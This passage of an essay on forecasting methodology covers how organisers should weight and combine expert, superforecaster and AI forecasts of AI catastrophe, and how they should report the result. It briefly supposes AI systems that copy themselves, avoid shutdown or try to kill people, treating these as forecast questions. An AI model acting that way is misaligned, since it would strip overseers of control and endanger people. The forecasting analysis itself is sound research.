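If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as one question, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

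Superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The overall tie therefore doesn't show that the groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

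Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, several times the largest difference between groups, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

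The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Whether skill carries over

Cooke's classical model relies on skill on the seed questions carrying over to the target question. This is plausible when the two are similar, as with the Great Lakes panel's questions about fish landings. An organiser who wanted to weight the XPT's extinction forecasts would have to use the 38 resolved questions as seeds, and those differ from the extinction questions in subject, time span and how rare the events are.

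The lack of correlation suggests that forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions were spread across the whole range of opinion about extinction. If so, weighting many participants by accuracy would give about the same figure as weighting them equally. But if the model's cut-off left only one or two people with any weight, the result would depend on their particular views. The lack of correlation doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over to long-run questions, because nobody knows which forecasts for 2100 are right.

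A standard significance test could also have missed a modest correlation, because scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, and luck explains 70% of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and beliefs is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, the test would miss a correlation of that size more than 40% of the time.

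There are good reasons to expect short-run forecasting skill to carry over to long-run questions to some extent. People who check base rates, read the fine print and update on new facts will probably do so whatever the time horizon. People who badly misunderstand current AI also have a poor starting point for forecasting 2100. And good calibration can extend across subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, over periods from hours to years. However, the researchers found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas, and they had no forecasts spanning decades.

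The success of the no-change rule is a strong reason to doubt that short-run accuracy shows skill at judging long-run risk. The rule gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, and it would keep scoring well until one happened. Short-run scoring therefore rewards people who expect things to stay the same, whether or not they can recognise the exceptions. AI has already produced some exceptions. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress.

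A good record of forecasting AI capabilities may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo reviews the predictions Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 for the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI assistants, but he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that forecasters can't extend a line on a graph to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate.

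Nardo's evidence comes mostly from one forecaster and an informal count of hits and misses, but the argument applies directly to the XPT. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI capabilities, but the two groups disagreed about 2100 mainly over regulation and whether capable AI would cause harm. Superforecasters, with their short-run records on geopolitics, might do better on regulation. An organiser could keep separate records for capabilities and policy and use each for the matching part of the target. No questions have resolved on the last part, which is whether a very capable AI would try to kill people and succeed.

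### How many questions would settle 3% against 0.38%

Suppose an organiser could ask many independent questions, each about a different danger to which the experts give 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. After each question resolves, the organiser divides the probability one group gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other group gave it. Multiplying the results across questions gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the first group over the second. A ratio of 20 would be fairly strong evidence.

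Each disaster that happens multiplies the ratio by 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9, in the experts' favour. Each one that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027, in the superforecasters' favour. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If 3% is right, the experts' expected gain per question is

0.03 ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A ratio of 20 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so reaching it takes about 83 questions on average. If 0.38% is right, the superforecasters' expected gain is

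0.0038 ln(0.0038/0.03) + 0.9962 ln(0.9962/0.97) ≈ 0.019,

and reaching the same ratio takes about 160 questions.

Even 83 questions might not be enough. If the experts are right, the ratio will reach 20 only if at least three of the 83 disasters happen, and the chance of that is 46%. There is also an 8% chance that none happens, and the evidence would then favour the superforecasters by 9 to 1 even though they were wrong.

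The questions would have to be about smaller disasters, since nobody could score a forecast after extinction. The organiser would need to assume that accuracy on smaller disasters carries over to extinction, which is the kind of assumption in dispute. Many of the dangers would also have common causes, so it would take far more than 83 questions to get the same information.

Waiting for the tournament's deadlines won't help much either. If AI causes no catastrophe by the end of 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003, because both groups thought a catastrophe by then was very unlikely. If there is still none by 2050, the ratio will be about 1.045.

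It is much easier to find out who is better at forecasting AI progress. If the groups kept differing by as much as they did on the four AI outcomes (24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters), reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 32 independent questions if the experts were right and about 41 if the superforecasters were. Identifying skilled individuals takes longer. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions, and the tournament that first identified superforecasters took nine months to build up long enough records.

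### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments work badly for this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring gives immediate feedback. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and awards a prize to whoever comes closest.

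Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why this might draw out honest beliefs. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same figure, their best choice is to do it too.

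More generally, suppose a forecaster cares about being right with strength *α* and about matching the others with strength *π*. If *T* is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and *M* is the average forecast they expect from the others, their best answer is

(*αT* + *πM*) / (*α* + *π*).

If they expect the others to be unbiased, *T* and *M* are equal and their best answer is their honest one. But suppose an insider with confidential information thinks the risk is 40%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right. The insider's best answer is then 17.5%.

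Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That works for an obscure foreign article, but not for a company's secret test results, which outsiders can't find by searching. Karger and colleagues also warn that people may distort their answers if they think the other team is biased, that they may be lazy, and that friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance.

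The main test of the method was a randomised experiment with 1,284 people. In early June 2021 they forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for a good Brier score, a second (the reciprocal group) for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. The reciprocal group's central forecasts were about as accurate as the Brier group's, and both beat the control group. When Karger and colleagues scored the full range of each forecast, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group. The experiment shows that predicting other people can motivate careful work. But the forecasts covered less than four weeks, and the superforecasters had good records on that kind of question, whereas nobody has such a record on extinction.

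In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. People with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' forecasts more accurately, tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. Weighting by reciprocal scores would therefore have lowered the combined forecast.

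There are two reasons not to do that. First, Hadshar reports that superforecasters did better only because they predicted other superforecasters well, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may just know how their colleagues think. Second, people tend to assume that others share their views, and the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. This would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI.

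Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores are related to short-run accuracy. If reciprocal scores predicted that accuracy well, people with better short-run records should also have given lower risk estimates, but the 2025 scores showed no such pattern. An organiser can still use reciprocal scoring to encourage effort, but it is a poor basis for weighting insiders against superforecasters.

### Early-warning questions

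An early-warning question asks about an event in the next few years that would change people's minds about the long run. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project, published in 2024, to find such questions for AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate a topic together. The "concerned" group had 11 domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic 80.

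The concerned and sceptical groups barely converged. The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of the public and political attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and they had talked by video as well as in writing. The XPT's slow comment threads are therefore unlikely to be the main reason its participants didn't converge.

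The institute called the most useful questions cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the institute's examples of a typical good crux, a concerned participant with a forecast of 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%, and would raise it to 29.7% if the event didn't happen. A sceptic at 1% might see a 20% chance of a different event that would raise their forecast to 3.4%, and would lower it to 0.4% if that event didn't happen.

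Events before 2030 can't do much to settle the disagreement because much of it concerns later dates. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The Wharton School profile *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* lists a 2025 paper on two such collaborations, in which the groups' forecasts also moved closer together as the time horizon lengthened.

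An organiser can still use the cruxes by asking panelists to write down now what they would forecast for each way a crux could resolve, then holding them to those forecasts when it does. This would make it harder for anyone to explain away an awkward result. It would show whether people changed their minds as they said they would, but not whether their revised forecasts were accurate. One of the project's most informative cruxes was whether a participant's peers would change their own views, so the answers are also less independent than they look.

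More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The institute says it is still an open question how much success in 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

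### Whether to prefer the superforecasters

Clancy needed risk estimates to work out whether speeding up science does more good than harm, because new biology could help terrorists design deadly viruses. The annual extinction risk Clancy derived from the XPT forecasts was 140 times as high with the experts' answers as with the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, faster science is worthwhile unless one values the distant future extremely highly.

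Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters in that May 2024 report, and had a reasonable case for doing so at the time. The superforecasters had proven records, had heard the experts' arguments for months with money at stake, and still gave low figures. They had also done better at reciprocal scoring. The experts were an unusual sample, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

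The 2025 scores weakened that case. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and did worse on AI, and the most accurate participants did not tend to give low estimates of risk. The experts' unusual background is still a reason to doubt their 3%, but it isn't evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38%. The new scores don't justify switching to the experts either, because their advantage on AI comes from four closely related outcomes, all about capabilities.

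Some decisions are the same whichever group gets more weight. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. An organiser should therefore ask the client early whether 3% and 0.38% would lead to different decisions. If they wouldn't, the money for a long set of seed questions is better spent elsewhere.

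## Combining the numbers

Suppose a panel has 60 insiders who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, 30 academics who all say 5%, and 10 superforecasters who all say 1%. Members of real groups usually disagree, but these invented answers make it easy to see what each formula does.

| Formula | Each person counts equally | Each group counts equally | Insiders 0.2, academics 0.2, superforecasters 0.6 |
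|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Linear pool | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.76% | 0.34% |

The formula matters about as much as the weights. With the linear pool, weighting groups equally instead of weighting people equally divides the result by 1.4. Switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds, while still weighting groups equally, divides it by 1.4 again. Raising the superforecasters' weight from a third to 0.6 divides the linear pool by 1.5. An organiser who announces "equal weights" could therefore still report either 7.6% or 3.7%.

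Recruitment can have an even larger effect. If the organiser had found 10 insiders and 60 superforecasters instead of the reverse, and counted each person equally, the linear pool would be 3.1% instead of 7.6%.

### The median and the linear pool

To find the median, the organiser sorts the forecasts and takes the one at which the running total of weight reaches half. Its main attraction is that a few absurd answers can't move it, but it ignores how far apart the forecasts are. In the invented panel, the 60 insiders are a majority, so the median is 10% whether the superforecasters say 1% or one in a billion. If 21 insiders dropped out, the median would halve to 5%.

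The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each common formula gives the correct probability. The linear pool is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and each account's weight is the probability that it applies. If an organiser thinks one of the three groups is right about AI but has no idea which, the linear pool gives a 5.3% chance of catastrophe.

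The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another argument for the linear pool. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The linear pool gives each event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97%. An organiser can rescale the three figures to total 100%, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

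Very low forecasts have almost no effect on the linear pool. If the superforecasters answered one in a million instead of 1%, the equal-group figure would fall only from 5.3% to 5.0%. High outliers change the pool much more. A reader of the post gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying.

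Some organisers drop outliers before averaging. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, calls this a trimmed opinion pool. On a panel with distinct groups, trimming can remove a whole group's point of view. Cutting the ten lowest and ten highest of the 100 answers would remove those of all ten superforecasters and ten of the 60 insiders, raising the linear pool from 7.6% to 8.1%.

### The geometric mean of odds

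The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the panelists' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average of log-odds:

ln *O* = *w*₁ ln *o*₁ + *w*₂ ln *o*₂ + … + *w*ₙ ln *o*ₙ, and *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*).

The three groups' odds are 1 to 9, 1 to 19 and 1 to 99. The cube root of 9 × 19 × 99 is 25.7, so the geometric mean of the odds is 1 to 25.7, a probability of 3.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one.

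*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. On this view, going from 1% to 0.01% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 1%, so the formula should respond to both changes, and it does. For example, if the superforecasters said one in a million instead of 1%, the equal-group result would fall from 3.7% to 0.18%.

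Whether that is a strength depends on where the very low forecasts come from. Another reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities. On an AI panel, though, insiders see new results first, and in the invented panel their 10% is the least extreme forecast.

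*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample to the idea that forecasts further from 50% reflect more knowledge. One expert thinks a coin is fair and gives a particular sequence of 20 tosses a chance of about one in a million. Another gives that sequence 10%, which is much closer to 50%, yet the second expert is the one claiming special knowledge. Likewise, a high forecast of an unprecedented event can reflect more evidence than a low one.

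The XPT organisers' survey of college graduates showed that very low forecasts also depend on whether the questionnaire asks for percentages or odds. The geometric mean of odds would carry much of that effect into the combined forecast. A single answer of zero is worse, because it makes the combined forecast zero. If one of the ten superforecasters says zero and each person counts equally, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a combined forecast of 6.0%, and one in a billion gives 5.6%.

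If every forecast is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the linear pool with the same weights. Anyone who wants a reassuring or an alarming figure therefore has a reason to prefer one method over the other.

The geometric mean of odds has done slightly better on ordinary questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several formulas on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.117, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool, with recent forecasts given more weight in all three. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of formula on these questions.

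These tests offer little guidance for a panel split between 10% and 1% on something that has never happened. For such a panel, the linear pool is probably the better way to combine the groups' forecasts. The XPT groups' lasting disagreement about what very capable AI would do seems to come more from rival accounts of the world, at most one of which is right, than from different amounts of the same evidence. The case for linear pooling is weaker within a group, whose members may share an account and differ mainly in how they turn it into a number.

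The choice of formula within each group also matters, because members of real groups disagree. Suppose nine of the ten superforecasters say 0.1% and the tenth says 9.1%. Their average is still 1%, but their median is 0.1% and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.16%. An organiser who takes each group's median and then averages the medians has used two formulas and should report both.

### Extremizing

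Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor *γ* greater than one, which moves the forecast away from 50%:

ln *O*′ = *γ* ln *O*.

Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from the middle, because each forecaster usually knows only part of the evidence and so stays too close to it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it doesn't behave like a forecast based on everyone's information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that, for a pool closely related to the geometric mean of odds, a *small* push is more likely to help than to hurt, though it isn't guaranteed to improve the forecast on any particular question.

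How far to push the combined forecast away from the experts' average, and in which direction, depends on what they would have believed without their evidence. Suppose two experts find independent evidence and both end up at 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the right answer is 10%. But if both started at 10%, their combined evidence is 9 to 1 in favour, and the right answer is 50%.

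The usual formula assumes a starting point of 50%, which makes little sense for a catastrophe. With a different starting point, whose odds are *b*, the formula becomes

ln *O*′ = ln *b* + *γ*(ln *O* − ln *b*).

With groups counted equally and *γ* = 1.5, the invented panel's 3.7% falls to 0.76% if the starting point is 50%, which is lower than any panelist's forecast. If the starting point is 1%, the same *γ* raises it to 7.1%. Nobody knows the right starting point for an AI catastrophe, and panelists would probably disagree about it as much as they do about the answer.

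The evidence is mixed even on ordinary questions. The extremized version did best in the 2014 geopolitical study. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score by only 0.001 and clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that simple extremizing considerably improved forecasts from language models, which tend to hedge, for example by answering 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

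Extremizing also makes a forecast worse if panelists have the same evidence, because it then counts that evidence more than once. There should be less reason to extremize after a Delphi process than before it, because the process is meant to share evidence. An organiser who has neither a factor fitted to the panel's own resolved questions nor an agreed starting point shouldn't extremize the target forecast.

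### How many people a group is worth

Counting each person equally gives the 60 insiders 60% of the weight. That would be right only if the insiders' mistakes were independent, but colleagues tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each panelist's error has variance *σ*², and a share *r* of it comes from something the whole group gets wrong. Averaging *n* people divides the personal part by *n* but leaves the shared part as it was. The error variance of the group's average is therefore

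*σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If errors are unrelated across groups, the most accurate weights are inversely proportional to these variances. If *σ*² and *r* are also the same in every group, each group's weight is proportional to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is the number of unrelated forecasters the group is worth, as given earlier.

If *r* is 0.5, the 60 insiders count as 1.97 unrelated forecasters, the 30 academics as 1.94 and the 10 superforecasters as 1.82. The best weights are then 34%, 34% and 32%, and the linear pool is 5.4%, almost the same as the pool with equal group weights. With another 60 insiders, the insider group would still count as only 1.98 forecasters. A group of two counts as 1.33, two thirds as much as a group of 60.

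The result changes fairly little if *r* is lower. When *r* is 0.1, insiders should get 40% of the weight and superforecasters 24%, and the linear pool is 6.0%. Weights proportional to headcount are right only if *r* is zero. Unequal weights may still be justified, since one group's members may be more accurate than another's, but that is a reason to look at the groups' accuracy, which headcount doesn't measure.

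Groups can also share errors, as when insiders, academics and superforecasters all underestimated progress in mathematics. An error common to every group makes the combined forecast less accurate than one would expect from the number of panelists, but it doesn't change the best weights, because it stays the same size in any weighted average.

Epidemic forecasters have measured how much such errors reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that combining models of infectious disease improved accuracy by 34%, whereas unbiased models with unrelated errors would have improved it by 97%. One cluster contained 14 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86, which by the formula above made them equivalent to 1.15 models with unrelated errors.

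Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found an even more extreme case. They asked 15 language models for rough estimates of quantities, putting each question to each model about 350 times. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by just 1.7%, because each model made nearly the same mistake on a question every time. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

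An organiser can estimate *r* for a human panel by comparing panelists' errors on the seed questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. Correlations between employees of the same company may well be higher. An estimate from only ten or fifteen seed questions will be rough, but the invented panel's linear pool falls only from 6.0% to 5.4% as *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

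### Shifting a forecast instead of cutting its weight

*Bias* is error in a consistent direction, and *noise* is scatter around it. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing the bias from each forecast before combining the forecasts. The order matters because weighting reduces noise well but does little to remove bias.

*Are All Experts Equally Good* (2018) found widespread bias in the earnings forecasts of stock-market analysts. Apart from bias, the analysts differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points. The paper also notes that bias is easier to observe and correct than other kinds of error. If a forecaster's answers are consistently too high, whoever combines the forecasts can lower them, but nobody can correct a random mistake without already knowing the answer.

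Suppose the organiser suspects that a conflict of interest makes insiders report half the odds they believe. Their reported odds of 1 to 9 would then mean they believe the odds are 2 to 9, or 18%. If they instead report double the odds they believe, the same report would mean they believe the odds are 1 to 18, or 5%.

With equal group weights, correcting for insiders having halved their odds raises the linear pool from 5.3% to 8.1%. If the organiser instead responds to the conflict of interest by cutting the insiders' weight from a third to 0.2 and splitting the rest between the other groups, the pool falls to 4.4%, further from the correct figure. Had insiders doubled their odds, the correct figure would be 3.8%, and the lower weight would have moved the pool towards it, but not far enough.

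Lowering the weight makes more sense if the organiser suspects shading but doesn't know its direction, because an unknown bias adds another error that the whole group shares. Suppose each group's average would otherwise have a typical error of one unit of log-odds. If insiders are equally likely to have halved or doubled their odds, their ideal weight in an average of log-odds falls from a third to about a quarter. This is still a crude fix, because readers see a slightly different number and no sign of the doubt behind it. Keeping the 10% and showing that the insiders' true belief may lie anywhere from 5% to 18% is more informative.

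Weighting can exactly correct one kind of distortion. Tammet and colleagues consider sources who have independent evidence but exaggerate their log-odds by a constant factor. If a forecaster doubles the log-odds, a belief of 25% is reported as 10% and a belief of 75% as 90%. When the organiser adds up the log-odds, giving this source half the usual weight undoes the exaggeration. An overconfident panelist may fit this description. A panelist who slants every answer towards safety doesn't, because correcting the slant requires shifting the log-odds in the opposite direction, and a weight only scales them.

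Two forecasters with the same Brier score can therefore need different treatment. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) separates differences in accuracy into bias, noise and information (how well forecasts track what happens). A language model trained on the Brier score improved mostly in information, while one trained on a logarithmic score also gained a good deal from lower noise.

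An organiser needs a track record to estimate the size of any correction, and insiders have none for long-run forecasts of harm. As with the stock analysts, short-run seed questions may not reveal the bias. The organiser should therefore report corrections for suspected motives separately, next to the main figure, and state their assumed direction and size.

### AI forecasters as a fourth group

An organiser can now add AI systems to the panel at little cost. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were about level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has shown whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage prices from prediction markets, where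 people bet on outcomes.

At least one forecasting system seems to add information that the market price lacks. Alur and colleagues tested their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, on 1,610 prediction-market questions. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone.

Metaculus has compared AI forecasters (bots) with skilled people more directly, by asking both the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a gap far from statistically significant. A year earlier the bots had been 20 points behind. But when Metaculus pooled all 274 bots instead of just the ten best, they were 12 points behind.

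According to Metaculus, the best single bot in spring 2026 was 4.5 points behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Metaculus had chosen the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so the small teams' success wasn't just the result of picking bots after seeing the results. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus combined yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which follows the majority, and most of the bots were mediocre.

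Shared errors limit what the extra bots can add. Spiro gave 568 resolved questions to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, 274 bots are equivalent to 1.3 bots with uncorrelated errors. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, but newer ones also resemble each other. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best combination of five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace. It ranked only third by itself but differed most from the other leading models. Removing it worsened the score by 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. The size of the gain is uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues work for Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, and they used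 the same questions to choose the best combination and to score it.

Counting each bot as a person would let whoever can run the most copies set the result. Suppose an organiser adds 274 bots to the invented panel, all forecasting 2%. If every forecaster has equal weight, the linear pool falls from 7.6% to 3.5%. If every group has equal weight and the bots form a fourth group, the pool falls from 5.3% to 4.5%.

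Even a fourth of the weight may be too much for a question about AI catastrophe. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that both people and AI systems have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, but AI solved one. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Many questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments regulate AI.

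AI forecasts are also not independent of the human ones. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the pattern of the three models' biases across five subjects and that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. Five subjects are very few, but models trained on human writing probably pick up human mistakes. Panelists may also consult a model before they answer, in which case the organiser counts the model's forecast twice, once directly and once through the panelist's answer. Asking panelists on the form which AI tools they used would at least show how often this happens.

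For now, the sensible approach is to use a small team of AI systems built on different models, choose them by their records on other questions, and report their forecasts separately from the human panel's. The organiser should name each system's maker, as they would a panelist's employer, because some makers, such as xAI and Google DeepMind, also develop frontier AI.

### What to report

Readers can judge a combined forecast only if they can take it apart again. An organiser should do the following:

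- Before anyone forecasts, write down the weights, the formula used within and between groups, and the rules for zeros, trimming and extremizing. Publish this plan with its date. Someone who has already seen the invented panel's answers could find a respectable argument for any figure from 2.2% to 7.6%.
- Show each group separately, with the number of people invited, the number who answered, the median, the average, and the 25th and 75th percentiles. List AI systems as their own group, with their versions.
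- State any suspected bias as a direction and a size, give the evidence for it, and show the forecast with and without the correction.
- Publish a table that changes one choice at a time, including choices that the organiser thinks are wrong.

For the invented panel, with a linear pool and equal group weights as the plan, the table would look like this:

| Change to the plan | Combined forecast |
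|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| Count each person equally | 7.6% |
| Give superforecasters 0.6 and the other groups 0.2 each | 3.6% |
| Leave insiders out | 3.0% |
| Use the geometric mean of odds | 3.7% |
| Assume insiders halved their odds | 8.1% |
| Assume insiders doubled their odds | 3.8% |
| Add AI systems at 2% as a fourth group | 4.5% |

A government that would act on any risk above 2% can act without deciding which row is right. If its threshold is 5%, the decision depends on which row it uses, and the organiser should tell the government that.
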